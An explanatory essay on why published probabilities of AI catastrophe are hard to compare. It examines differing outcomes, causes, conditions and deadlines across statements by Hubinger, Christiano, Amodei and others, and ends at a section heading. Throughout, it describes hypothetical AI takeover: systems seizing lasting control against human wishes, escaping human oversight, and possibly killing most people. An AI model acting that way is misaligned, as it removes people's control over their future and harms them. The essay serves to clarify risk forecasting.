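# Why published AI doom probabilities are often not comparable

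## What a published doom probability says and what it leaves out

P(doom) is shorthand for the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) leads to disaster. Researchers, company executives and commentators publish their own values as single percentages, ranging from 0% to more than 99%. One of the most widely read came from Evan Hubinger, who leads research at the AI company Anthropic on alignment, or making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. On 8 September 2026, responding on the social network X to the public resignation of a colleague, Jacob Coxon, Hubinger wrote that AI "could kill all humans" and added: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* reproduces the post.

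Hubinger's estimate is precise about the outcome for a published doom probability. All humans die, so a catastrophe with survivors would not count, and neither would a future in which people live under the control of machines. The newsletter Interconnects considers the chance of complete extinction too low to be worth discussing, but it credited Hubinger with being clear and complained that others in the debate use "existential risk" to mean very different things. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, gave a looser outcome in the same exchange, "extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Hubinger also gave a deadline, roughly September 2036. The percentage is only a lower bound, so it would fit a belief of either 11% or 60%.

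Hubinger published his estimate without stating its conditions. He said in the same post that he considers the risk from present models low and worries about superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks) that arises when AI systems improve themselves. He did not say whether the 10% already includes the chance that nobody builds superintelligence by 2036, or whether he assumed that somebody will. He also did not say what he assumed governments and companies would do in the meantime. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, added a condition that Hubinger had not stated, "without proper safeguards", and changed "more than 10%" to 10%.

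Hubinger's wording also leaves unclear how he arrived at his figure. He says "I personally think", which marks it as his own belief and not a company forecast. But he may have relied purely on his own reasoning, adjusted the figure towards his colleagues' views, or calculated it from a chain of smaller probabilities, and the same person can get quite different numbers with these methods.

### Origin of the term

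The earliest known use of "p(doom)" is in a comment that the programmer Tim Tyler posted in May 2009 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI risk. Tyler, a sceptic, wondered why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom), and his examples, such as the Doomsday Clock, were about the end of the world in general, not AI. The term stayed within a small community until 2023, when OpenAI released its GPT-4 model and well-known researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn of catastrophe. It reached a mass audience in September 2026, when Coxon's resignation post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

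### Credence and calibration

In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt used parish death records to work out that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay against p(doom), uses Graunt's figure as its example of a probability that anyone can check by repeating the calculation. The figure is a frequency, a count of how often something happened among many similar cases.

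Hubinger's 10% is a credence, meaning a degree of belief expressed as a probability. It cannot be a frequency, because AI has never killed all humans and there is no collection of similar worlds in which to count extinctions. Someone with a 10% credence in extinction considers it as likely as drawing a red ball at random from an urn of ten red balls and ninety white ones. Credences must be consistent with one another, though consistent credences can still be inaccurate. Someone who gives 10% to extinction by 2036, for example, must give 90% to no extinction by then and at least 10% to extinction by 2100.

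Axios observed that inside a laboratory, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while the public hears it as it would hear a safety warning about an aircraft. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* reports that Hinton, who has given figures of his own, told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just giving you their gut feeling". Putting a number on a gut feeling can still be useful because, as the explainer *What is "p(doom)"?* points out, "I'm optimistic" may mean a probability below 1% to one speaker and below 20% to another, and words alone would hide the difference.

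The usual test of a person's credences is calibration, the match between the probabilities they state and how often the events occur. A forecaster is well calibrated at 17% if about 17% of the events they gave that probability occur. Superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-term forecasts, earn their reputation largely through calibration. But calibration is a property of a long run of forecasts, not of a single one. If people are still alive in 2036, that won't refute a 10% credence in extinction by then, because the same credence implies a 90% chance of survival. If extinction does happen, nobody will be left to check the forecast. A good record on elections and wars gives some reason to trust a forecaster's habits of thought, but, as Cosmos Institute argues, those forecasts had short horizons and similar past events to draw on, and a forecast of extinction has neither.

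The same essay also draws on the philosopher Alan Hájek to argue that before anyone can assign a probability to a one-off event, they have to decide what kind of event it is. AI-caused extinction could be classed as a new technology going wrong, a catastrophe for a whole species, or an unprecedented change in the nature of intelligence. Each description suggests a different starting point for the estimate, and according to the essay, there is no principled way to choose among them.

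The AI doom probabilities in the Cosmos Institute's essay do not all cover the same outcome or period. Its average of about 14% comes from a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a probability for extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment (humans survive but lose control over their future) within 100 years. Hubinger's figure covers only extinction, within ten years. The Cosmos Institute concludes that figures running from 0% to 99%, with no means of settling who is right, are about as useful as no number. It compares AI researchers to cardiologists who study the same scans and put the probability of heart failure anywhere between 0.1% and 99%, but those cardiologists are all estimating the probability of one event in one patient. Some of the spread between published AI figures is surely real disagreement, but readers can't tell how much from the percentages alone.

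### Conditional probability

A conditional probability is the probability of an outcome on the assumption that something else is true. The notation P(A | B) stands for the probability of A given B, and its definition is

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B).

Let D stand for the death of all humans through AI by 2036, and S for the arrival of superintelligence by then. D can come about with superintelligence or without it, so

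P(D) = P(D | S) × P(S) + P(D | not S) × P(not S).

Hubinger considers the risk from present models low, so suppose for simplicity that the second term, the risk without superintelligence, is zero. Suppose also, for illustration, that he gives superintelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2036. If his "more than 10%" is the overall probability P(D), then his probability of extinction given superintelligence is more than 20%. If it is the conditional probability P(D | S), his overall probability could be little more than 5%. The post is compatible with both readings.

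Other people give only a conditional prediction. In the same week, Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who had just joined its board, wrote that he expects humanity to lose control permanently if it builds superintelligence without more robust alignment. His remark, which Axios quotes, has a clear condition and a fairly clear outcome but no percentage or date. Nobody can derive his overall p(doom) from it without knowing how likely he thinks the condition is.

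### The form of a complete statement

A complete statement of a doom probability would have this form: speaker S, on date d and using method M, assigns probability p to outcome E happening by time T, given conditions C. Hubinger's post includes five of these seven parts.

| Part | What it specifies | Hubinger's statement |
|---|---|---|
| p | the probability | more than 10% |
| S | the person whose estimate it is | Evan Hubinger |
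| d | the date of the estimate | 8 September 2026 |
| E | the outcome | AI kills all humans |
| T | the deadline | "within the next decade", so about September 2036 |
| C | the assumed conditions | missing |
| M | the method, or kind of estimate | missing, apart from "I personally think" |

Two figures are directly comparable only if E, T, C and M match. The speaker and the date may differ. If everything else is equal, two speakers who give different figures disagree, and one speaker who gives different figures on two dates has changed their mind. The date also matters when the deadline is relative, because "within the next decade" ends three years earlier in an interview from 2023 than in a post from 2026.

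A mismatch in E or T often shifts the number in a predictable direction. Marks's "extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)" includes everything in Hubinger's outcome and more, so any consistent person must give it at least as high a probability over the same period and under the same conditions. A later deadline can only raise the figure or leave it unchanged. Different conditions can move it either way. Extinction is presumably more likely if companies race to build superintelligence, and less likely if governments stop them. The number also depends on method. A researcher who finds the arguments for catastrophe convincing might arrive at 50% alone, then report 15% after noticing how many informed colleagues disagree. Both numbers would be honest, but comparing the 50% with somebody else's 15% would suggest a disagreement that may not exist.

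Missing details can also create false agreement. Axios wrote that influential people had echoed Hubinger's position for years, and cited Hinton's 10–20% for extinction, Elon Musk's figure of up to 20% for "the risk", and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". The article gives no deadline for Hinton's or Amodei's estimate. Hinton's is for the same outcome as Hubinger's, but things could go really badly with most people still alive. The numbers all lie between 10% and 25%, but because the outcomes and dates are so loosely defined, this is weak evidence that the four men believe the same thing.

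### Early complaints about the ambiguity

People who use the term p(doom) have noticed the problem themselves. In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, a LessWrong post, King (2024) urged those who want to reduce the risk to stop using the term, partly because explicit probabilities strike most people as odd and a high p(doom) had become a badge of membership in a subculture. King also objected that nobody could be sure what the number referred to, which is the problem that matters for comparison. A speaker might mean the chance that AI kills us within 5 to 10 years, or within 80 to 200 years, or the chance that we die shortly after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches humans across most intellectual work) or of superintelligence. King guessed that there were about ten more meanings, and noted separately that some people report what their own reasoning suggests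 while others report their final judgement.

One person's p(doom) can vary widely depending on which of these meanings is used. Someone might doubt that superintelligence is near but think it would be very hard to control. They might give it a 5% chance of arriving within ten years and an 80% chance within a hundred, and give extinction a 50% chance of following shortly after it arrives. If they ignore every other route to extinction, they could truthfully give their p(doom) as about 2.5% within ten years, about 40% within a hundred years, or 50% if superintelligence arrives.

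A second person might give superintelligence an even chance of arriving within ten years but think extinction would follow only 5% of the time. The ten-year figure is again 2.5%, although the two people disagree about nearly everything that went into it. King made the related point that each meaning of p(doom) depends on a different dispute, such as whether today's language models can lead to AGI at all, how quickly AGI would become superintelligence, or how hard superintelligence is to align. People make no progress when they argue about the wrong one.

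The campaign group PauseAI warns at the top of its *List of p(doom) values* that people use different definitions and often leave out the time horizon, which makes comparison "a bit difficult". The list's note on Hinton specifies extinction in the next 30 years if AI is unregulated. Axios printed his figure without that deadline or condition.

A reader of King's post imagined a conversation between Alice and Bob. Alice says her p(doom) is 90%, meaning that humans will very probably lose control of their future. She is not especially worried that AI will kill everyone. Bob thinks she means that it will, which he finds implausible, so he answers that his own p(doom) is about 5% and that building AI is worth the risk. But he also thinks humans are 95% likely to lose control permanently, and he accepts this for the sake of progress. Alice leaves believing that he considers loss of control 5%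 likely. They nearly agree about what will happen, but they never discuss their actual disagreement, which is about whether that future is acceptable.

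## Which outcome is meant and which causes count

Alice and Bob misunderstood each other because Alice's "doom" included a permanent loss of human control, while Bob's included only mass death. Readers can misunderstand published figures in the same way, because the people who give them have at least six different outcomes in mind and often don't say how directly AI must cause the outcome for it to count.

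### Six outcomes and how they overlap

Extinction, the strictest outcome, means that no humans remain alive. The death of most humans is wider, and usually means more than half. Wider still is a global catastrophe, which in recent forecasting studies means an event that kills at least about 10% of the world's people within a few years. An event that kills everyone also kills most people, and an event that kills most people also kills a tenth of them. For such events, a consistent person's probabilities must satisfy

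P(extinction) ≤ P(most humans die) ≤ P(at least 10% die).

The rule fails if the deaths are slow. If people gradually stopped having children and the last human died in 2300, humanity would be extinct without a global catastrophe in this sense.

AI takeover and disempowerment are defined by loss of human control, not by deaths. In an AI takeover, AI systems gain lasting control against human wishes, and they may kill everyone, some people or nobody. A takeover that leaves survivors is one route to disempowerment, the permanent loss of human control. Disempowerment could also happen without any AI system seizing power, if companies, governments and armies gradually handed decisions to AI until people could no longer take them back.

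The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord define existential catastrophe by the loss of humanity's potential, so their definitions include some futures in which billions of people are alive. Bostrom's definition covers any outcome that wipes out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limits its potential. Ord's is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which can mean extinction, a collapse of civilisation with no recovery, or a dystopia with no way out.

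Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe concerns intelligent life from Earth, while Ord's concerns humanity's potential. The difference matters for AI because AI systems built by humans would arguably be intelligent life from Earth too. If they replaced humanity and created a civilisation of great value, human extinction might not be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition. It more plainly would be by Ord's, unless humanity's potential includes whatever those AI systems achieve.

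Global catastrophes and existential catastrophes overlap, but neither category contains the other. The Black Death may have killed about 10% of the world's population, but humanity recovered. An AI takeover could be permanent without killing anyone. A forecast of one kind of catastrophe therefore can't serve as an upper or lower limit for the other.

### A comfortable takeover

These definitions differ clearly on a hypothetical future in which AI systems take control peacefully and permanently. The systems stop people from building rival AI and from settling space but impose few other restrictions, and human welfare rises quickly.

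About four billion galaxies are within reach of a civilisation that starts from the Solar System. If AI systems took all of them and left humans only the Solar System, people could live very well and still have lost nearly everything they might have had. This would be an AI takeover and would disempower humanity, but it wouldn't be extinction, mass death or a global catastrophe. By Bostrom's definition it would be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would have lost so much. Many people who talk about doom would not call this outcome doom, and some object to calling a risk existential when everybody goes on existing. Someone could therefore put the probability of doom at 20% and of existential catastrophe at 90% without contradiction.

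In July 2025, Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, put existential risk from AI at 0–10%. If he meant it in Bostrom's sense, he was fairly confident that humans will keep much of their potential. If he meant only extinction, he could have given the same range even if he expected AI to run the world.

In a small poll on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, participants picked the mildest outcome they would still call doom. The scale ran from mass suffering and extinction, through several kinds of takeover, to a richer but much more unequal world. About 80% of the 21 respondents did not count disempowerment. Assuming that AGI arrives, the median probability was 15% for a catastrophe with mass loss of life and also 15% for disempowerment without it. Someone who gave both median answers would have a p(doom) of 15% by the majority's definition, or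 30% if disempowerment counted. The medians are very weak estimates, because only twelve people answered the question about catastrophe and between five and seven answered the one about disempowerment. But even readers interested enough to answer the poll did not share a definition of doom.

One participant put disempowerment without mass death at 60% and catastrophe much lower, and pointed out that the definition matters enormously for someone with those estimates. Another objected to the middle of the scale, arguing that a takeover that left humans comfortable could not last, because humans who are powerless, useless and in the way will end up dead. Eliezer Yudkowsky, probably the best-known advocate of the view that superintelligence would kill everyone, argues along similar lines. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his remark that an AI need not hate anyone,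 because "you're made of atoms that it can use for something else".

People who expect survivors reply that sparing humanity would use almost none of a superintelligence's resources, and that systems trained on human writing may retain some slight concern for humans. This dispute makes the ambiguity harder to notice. Anyone who agrees with Yudkowsky will give takeover and extinction nearly the same probability, so they have little reason to specify which one they mean. But their listeners may think humans would quite likely survive a takeover, and so give the two very different probabilities.

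### The wording of surveys and forecasting studies

Surveys and forecasting studies have to state the outcome in writing, so their figures are easier to interpret than an answer in an interview, but the outcomes they state are quite different. The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gives three versions of the survey's extinction question and a looser question about the long-run effects of AI that can outperform humans at every task.

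The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to improve forecasts, has used different outcomes in different studies. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a study of 22 people who disagreed sharply about the danger, used "existential catastrophe", defined with numerical thresholds, as its main outcome. *Conditional Trees*, by McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, used extinction. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard of forecasts made by AI models, which has separate questions for catastrophe and disempowerment.

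| Study and question | Outcome | Role of AI | Period | Does a comfortable takeover count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, main version | "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" | "future AI advances" cause it | none given | unclear |
| Same survey, loss-of-control version | same | "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causes it | none given | unclear |
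| Same survey, dated version | same | "future AI advances" cause it | "within the next 100 years" | unclear |
| Same survey, overall impact | "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | overall impact of human-level AI, assuming it exists | "in the long run" | up to the respondent |
| Forecasting Research Institute, adversarial collaboration | extinction or "unrecoverable collapse" | AI causes it | by 2100, or a collapse that begins before then | no |
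| McCaslin and colleagues | human extinction | AI causes it | by 2100 | no |
| Forecasting Research Institute, AIRO, general catastrophe | "kills at least 10% of the global population" | none required | several, up to 2100 | no |
| AIRO, AI catastrophe | a global catastrophe, as above | "AI was the proximate cause" | several, up to 2100 | no |
| AIRO, disempowerment | "AI-enabled human disempowerment" | AI enables it | several, up to 2100 | probably |

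The AI Impacts wording leaves each respondent to decide whether the comfortable takeover counts. The loss of control is permanent, but someone who values self-government above almost everything might consider it as "severe" as extinction, while someone who cares mostly about health and happiness might not. Each respondent gives a single percentage for extinction and disempowerment together, so readers cannot recover the probability of extinction alone. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted the same question for an audience at Harvard, so its figures have the same limitation.

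FRI's adversarial collaboration had the opposite problem. It defines civilisation as having collapsed beyond recovery only if world output stays below $1 trillion a year in 2022 dollars, roughly 1% of its actual level, or if fewer than a million people are alive. Either condition must last for at least a million uninterrupted years. An AI takeover that left people living comfortably would be far from meeting either condition.

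In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that FRI's definition covers only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe he expects from AI takeover. He expects the economy to grow enormously under AI control and some humans to survive. In one of his scenarios, AI systems kill billions of people while seizing power, then leave the survivors perhaps a billionth of all resources, which would be enough to support a huge population. In another, AI systems obtain legal rights, compete peacefully and end up owning nearly everything. Greenblatt regards both as existential catastrophes, but neither meets FRI's definition.

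Josh Rosenberg of FRI replied on the forum that the institute had originally wanted something closer to Ord's definition, but could not find satisfactory criteria for deciding whether an "unrecoverable dystopia" had arrived or humanity had lost its long-term potential. Its more worried advisers thought a definition covering extinction and collapse would be enough. As a check, FRI also asked participants how likely it was that more than 60% of humans would die within a five-year period before 2100. The sceptics' median was 1%, compared with 0.12% for existential catastrophe, but still far below the worried group's.

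Loss of control was even harder to define. FRI had asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. Greenblatt pointed out that this could include a future in which people willingly follow the advice of AI systems that serve them well, which hardly anyone would call doom. Rosenberg agreed that the question was imperfect and asked for better proposals.

### Paul Christiano's breakdown

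In April 2023 Christiano published separate probabilities for several outcomes, because people had misinterpreted some numbers he gave on a podcast. By "powerful AI" he meant AI capable enough to make human labour obsolete. His main estimates were:

- AI takeover, 22%. This consists of 15% for a takeover by systems that humans build and 7% for a later takeover by smarter systems that AI builds.
- Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI, 20%. Takeover accounts for 11%, and other causes, such as more destructive war or terrorism, for 9%.
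- Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI, 46%. This adds together the 22% for takeover, the 9% for mass death without takeover, and 15% for everything else, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments.

The three totals overlap, so adding them would count some futures two or three times. Splitting them into mutually exclusive futures makes the structure clearer.

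| Future | Probability | In the 22% for takeover? | In the 20% for mass death? | In the 46% for a ruined future? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes over and most humans die within ten years | 11% | yes | yes | yes |
| AI takes over and most humans survive those ten years | 11% | yes | no | yes |
| Most humans die without a takeover | 9% | no | yes | yes |
| Humanity ruins its future in some other way | 15% | no | no | yes |
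| None of these | 54% | no | no | no |

Christiano's estimates are less precise than the arithmetic suggests. He said the figures were precise to about half a significant figure, and that on different days he might say 33%, 50% or 66%. His takeover estimate has no ten-year limit, although he thought almost all of the probability fell within that period. When he added up the 46%, he also labelled the 9% for most humans dying as extinction, which he later admitted was imprecise.

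Even so, his p(doom) could be any of five estimates he held at once: 11% for mass death through takeover, 20% for mass death from any of these causes, 22% for takeover, 31% for takeover or mass death, or 46% for an irreversibly ruined future. A takeover that leaves people alive and comfortable counts toward the 22% and the 46%, but not the 20%.

On the podcast Bankless, Christiano had already given a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover with many or most humans dead, and had said that the overall chance of doom shortly after human-level AI might be as high as 50-50. Bove (2023), in *OpenAI’s former top safety researcher says there’s a ‘10 to 20% chance’*, led with the takeover estimate. Al-Sibai, in *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There’s a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse*, kept only the top of that range. Business Insider's *Ex-OpenAI researcher says there's a 50% chance AI development could end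 in 'doom'* (2023) used the overall figure, and The Independent also reported a "50/50 chance of doom". The headlines seem contradictory because they refer to different outcomes. The lower range fits the 11% in Christiano's breakdown, and the 50% fits his 46%.

Christiano's entry in Wikipedia's list of p(doom) values is 50%. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes that list as experts' estimates of the risk of human extinction from losing control of superintelligence. But Christiano gave 11% to a takeover in which most humans die within ten years, and that figure includes outcomes short of extinction. Anyone who relied on the paper's description would overstate his estimate of extinction risk more than fourfold.

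Christiano still separates control from survival. In September 2026, he predicted that humanity will lose control of superintelligence unless alignment improves, but he described mass death only as a possible result, saying that "most people could die", according to Axios.

Forecasters disagree about how much of doom is extinction, so no standard ratio can convert a doom figure into an extinction figure. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave a p(doom) of about 12% in 2025 and at least 9% for extinction by 2050, so extinction by 2050 makes up at least three quarters of his doom figure. In Christiano's breakdown, the death of most humans accounts for 20 of the 46 percentage points, or about 43%, and extinction for less than that. Their headline figures of 12% and 46% are much further apart than their views on extinction seem to be.

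### Dario Amodei's 25%

Other people gave Amodei's figure a more precise meaning when they repeated it. At a conference in Washington on 17 September 2025, the Axios chief executive Jim VandeHei asked him for his p(doom). Amodei said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they would go "really, really well". In the remarks quoted in Axios' *Amodei on AI*, he doesn't mention extinction or give a date. The article's definition of p(doom) as the probability that AI "destroys humanity" is Axios' own.

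According to Axios' post about the exchange, reproduced in TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'*, VandeHei asked how likely it is that AI "ends in disaster". TechRadar offered another interpretation, ranging from threats to societal systems and serious misuse to existential risk. Amodei may have had any of these in mind.

His two percentages add up to 100%, so taken literally they leave no room for a mixed or merely disappointing future, though he was probably speaking loosely. It's also unclear which percentage would include an AI takeover that leaves people comfortable.

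A year later, in the post that launched AIRO, the Forecasting Research Institute wrote that Amodei had estimated a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. The post links to the Axios article, which attributes neither the extinction nor the deadline to him. To show how widely forecasts vary, FRI compared this figure with experts' 2% for an AI-related catastrophe by 2050. FRI defines a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10% of the world's people. If Amodei did mean extinction over a similar period, he disagrees with the experts even more than the gap between 25% and 2% indicates. If he meant something broader, part of that gap comes from the definition.

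His other statements suggest something broader. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) summarises an essay he published that January as a warning of "civilization-level damage". According to the summary of a June Bloomberg interview, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), he reaffirmed a 10–25% chance of "civilizational collapse". Civilisation could collapse but leave many survivors, whose descendants might rebuild it. Such a collapse would be terrible, but it would not be extinction or even an existential catastrophe.

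### Which causes count

Two people can agree on the outcome and still disagree about whether AI caused it. Axios observed that "doom" is a catch-all that covers both people who use powerful AI as a weapon and AI systems that escape human control. Some people count only misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. Others add misuse, where a user deliberately causes harm with a system that does what the user wants, perhaps by designing a virus. The broadest definitions also include disasters that AI merely makes more likely, for example by speeding up an arms race.

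Suppose two nuclear powers race to automate their armed forces. One becomes convinced that the other is about to gain a decisive advantage, so its leaders order a first strike, and a billion people die. Every AI system worked as intended, and nobody used AI to commit mass murder. The missiles and the order to launch them are the direct cause of the deaths, but without AI there might have been no war. Someone who counts every disaster that would not have happened without AI would include this one, while someone worried only about rogue AI would leave it out.

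Christiano's 9% for mass death without a takeover includes wars of this sort that kill most of humanity. He was reluctant to say such deaths came "from AI" when AI had only sped up the changes that led to them, though he doubted that most people would find the distinction comforting. His estimate for most humans dying is 11% if only takeover counts and 20% if other causes count too.

A reviewer of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives a p(doom) of 2.6%, which covers only misaligned AI that kills or disempowers everyone. The reviewer gives about 8% for extinction or permanent disempowerment through other uses of AI in the near future. Given the same beliefs, a p(doom) that included both would be between 10% and 11%, about four times the stated figure.

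The AI Impacts survey asked about the same outcome with different causes. If human inability to control AI causes extinction, then AI advances have caused it too, so the loss-of-control version should get a probability no higher than the version about AI advances in general. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a median of 10% for loss of control and 5% for AI advances in general. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the result gives reason to doubt that respondents pay close attention to the cause specified in the question.

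AIRO's forecasts put bounds on the effect of the causal requirement. They give a 6% probability of a catastrophe by 2050 with AI as the proximate cause, and 8.5% for a catastrophe from any cause. Experts whom the Forecasting Research Institute asked similar questions in May and June 2026 gave 2% and 4.2%. The difference between the two figures includes both catastrophes to which AI contributed only indirectly and those unrelated to AI, such as a natural pandemic. Counting indirect contributions would therefore give a probability between 6% and 8.5% from the AI models, or between 2% and 4.2% from the experts, so that choice alone could roughly double the experts' figure.

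None of these figures subtracts the risk of disasters that AI might prevent. If AI gave humanity a 5% chance of extinction but removed a 3% chance of dying out in an engineered pandemic, the total risk would rise by only about two percentage points. A p(doom) of 5% would still be the correct probability that AI causes extinction, but it would overstate how much AI had increased the total risk.

In an October 2026 interview, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson included in his estimate every scenario in which humans doom themselves and AI plays a causal role. He gave a range of 5–50%, "depending on the definition of doom".

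## The time horizon

The probability depends on the deadline as well as on the outcome and its cause. A later deadline can raise the probability but never lower it, so a figure without a date is ambiguous. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, known for his research on expert forecasts, recommends tying a forecast to an objective measure, setting a deadline and waiting. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, remarks that waiting is "not wholly satisfactory" when the prediction is that everyone will die. A deadline is still useful because without one, nobody can tell how much danger the speaker expects in any given year.

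### Converting between periods

The simplest way to compare figures with different deadlines is to assume that the risk is the same in every period. Let h be the probability of the disaster in one period, provided that it has not happened already. The chance of getting through one period is 1 − h, and the chance of getting through n periods in a row is (1 − h)^n, so

P(disaster within n periods) = 1 − (1 − h)^n.

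If the risk of extinction is 10% per decade starting in 2026, the total risk by 2100 is about 54% (1 − 0.9^7.4, for about 7.4 decades). Adding 10% for each decade would give 74%, which is too high because each decade's risk applies only if humanity has survived until then.

The formula also works in reverse. If the risk is 10% by 2100, then h = 1 − 0.9^(1/7.4), or about 1.4% per decade. Under this assumption, "10% in the next decade" implies about seven times as much risk per decade as "10% by 2100".

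Axios reported Amodei's 25% estimate without a date. If he meant the next ten years, and the annual risk stayed constant, the probability would reach about 88% by 2100. If he meant by 2100, the same assumption would put the probability over the next ten years below 4%.

Aird's (2020) database of existential-risk estimates applies the same conversion to estimates of risk from all causes. The philosopher John Leslie put the risk of human extinction within five centuries at 30% or more, which becomes 6.9% per century. But the converted figure is right only if Leslie considered all five centuries equally dangerous. A 30% risk over the whole period is compatible with a risk of anywhere from nearly 0% to 30% in the first century.

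### When the conversion fails

Constant risk is a doubtful assumption for AI. Suppose someone who, like Hubinger, worries mainly about superintelligence expects it in the early 2030s. They think nearly all the danger lies in the few years after it arrives, because in that time people will either lose control of it or learn to control it and use it to guard against later threats. This person could give 10% for the next decade and 11% for the period to 2100. Applying the formula to the 10% would give 54% by 2100, about five times the person's actual estimate.

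Some people expect the danger to last longer, because each new generation of AI could raise the problem of control again. Christiano's 22% probability of AI takeover includes 7 percentage points for takeover by a later generation of AI. But he placed almost all of the 22% within ten years of powerful AI, so even his estimate would rise very little if he extended it to the end of the century.

The formula can also fail for somebody who thinks the risk is constant but doesn't know how large it is. Suppose they think the risk is equally likely to be 20% per decade or zero. Their probability for the first decade is 10%. By 2100 it is half of 1 − 0.8^7.4, or about 40%, rather than the 54% the formula gives. It is lower because each decade without a disaster is evidence that the risk is zero. In a more extreme case, someone might think there is a 10% chance that superintelligence is impossible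 to control and a 90% chance that controlling it is easy. If they also expect superintelligence soon, they will give about 10% for almost any deadline after it arrives.

When the risk changes over time, the general formula is

P(disaster within n periods) = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₙ),

where h₁ is the risk in the first period, h₂ the risk in the second if the disaster has not happened by then, and so on. It also shows what "ever" would mean as a deadline. Any constant risk above zero, however small, brings the total closer and closer to 100%. If the risk is instead 10% this century, 5% in the next and half as much again in each century after that, the total never goes above about 19%. Someone who gives a p(doom) with no deadline at all is therefore also making a claim about how safe the distant future will be.

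Sepulveda-Jimenez used three models to study how strongly such claims affect the probability that civilisation collapses beyond recovery within 1,000 years, from any cause. One model had a dangerous period followed by a safer one. Another made the risk depend on how technological capabilities and governance develop. Sepulveda-Jimenez fitted the models to forecasts of extinction by 2100, but the models' median probabilities for the 1,000 years ranged from about 1% to about 49%. Almost all of that spread came from the choice of model. The 1% is for a "post-alignment" case, so it may leave out some of the danger that the other figures include.

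### Calendar clocks and event clocks

Some forecasts run to a fixed date, such as "by 2100", while others cover a period that starts only when a particular event happens. Several of Christiano's estimates, for example, are for "within ten years of building powerful AI". Forecasters sometimes use both kinds of period in one set of answers. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) cites a 2014 survey of experts whose median answers gave a 50% chance of AI able to do most human jobs by 2040, and a 10% chance of superintelligence within two years after that.

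The same paper links the two clocks by splitting this century's risk from superintelligence into two parts, the probability that someone builds it this century and the probability that an existential catastrophe follows. For an earlier deadline T, the exact year of arrival matters too:

The probability of disaster by year T is a sum over every year t up to T. Each term is the probability that powerful AI arrives in year t, multiplied by the probability of disaster by T if it does.

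This equation leaves out disasters that happen without powerful AI. Powerful AI that arrives shortly before T adds little to the total, because most of the dangerous period comes after T.

Because of this, two people's figures can switch order if they expect powerful AI to arrive at different times. Suppose Clara is sure that it will arrive in 2033 and gives a 10% chance that most humans die within the ten years after that. David is sure that it will arrive in 2050 and gives 20%. Neither expects deaths on that scale outside the ten years after arrival.

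| Most humans die | Clara | David |
|---|---|---|
| within ten years of powerful AI | 10% | 20% |
| by the end of 2045 | 10% | 0% |
| by the end of 2060 | 10% | 20% |

David is twice as pessimistic as Clara about what powerful AI will do, but a journalist who asked them both about disaster by 2045 would conclude that only Clara was worried. This could happen even if they were less certain about when powerful AI will arrive. If David gave it a 30% chance of arriving by 2045, his probability of disaster by then would be at most 6%, still below Clara's.

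David's date is fairly ordinary among experts. According to *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, the median expert on a Forecasting Research Institute panel expected AGI by 2050.

An event clock separates a person's view of how dangerous AI is from their view of how soon it will come, but people may not agree on when the clock started. To address this, the panel's question counted AGI as having arrived only when more than half the panel members agree that it has.

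How much the time horizon matters depends on the scenario. A commenter on *Stop talking about p(doom)* pointed out that if an AI system improved suddenly and gained a decisive advantage, doom within a few years of AGI would be almost as likely as doom at any time, so the horizon would hardly matter. But the commenter added that people now worry about a much wider range of threats. If companies and governments gradually handed control to AI over half a century, an estimate covering only the ten years after AGI would miss most of the process.

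Journalists sometimes report a forecast timed from a future event as if it were timed from today. Fortune (2023) quoted Christiano's estimate of a 50-50 chance of doom "shortly after" human-level AI but introduced the remark as a warning about a possible calamity "in the near future". The two time frames match only if human-level AI is near.

### AIRO's forecasts for four deadlines

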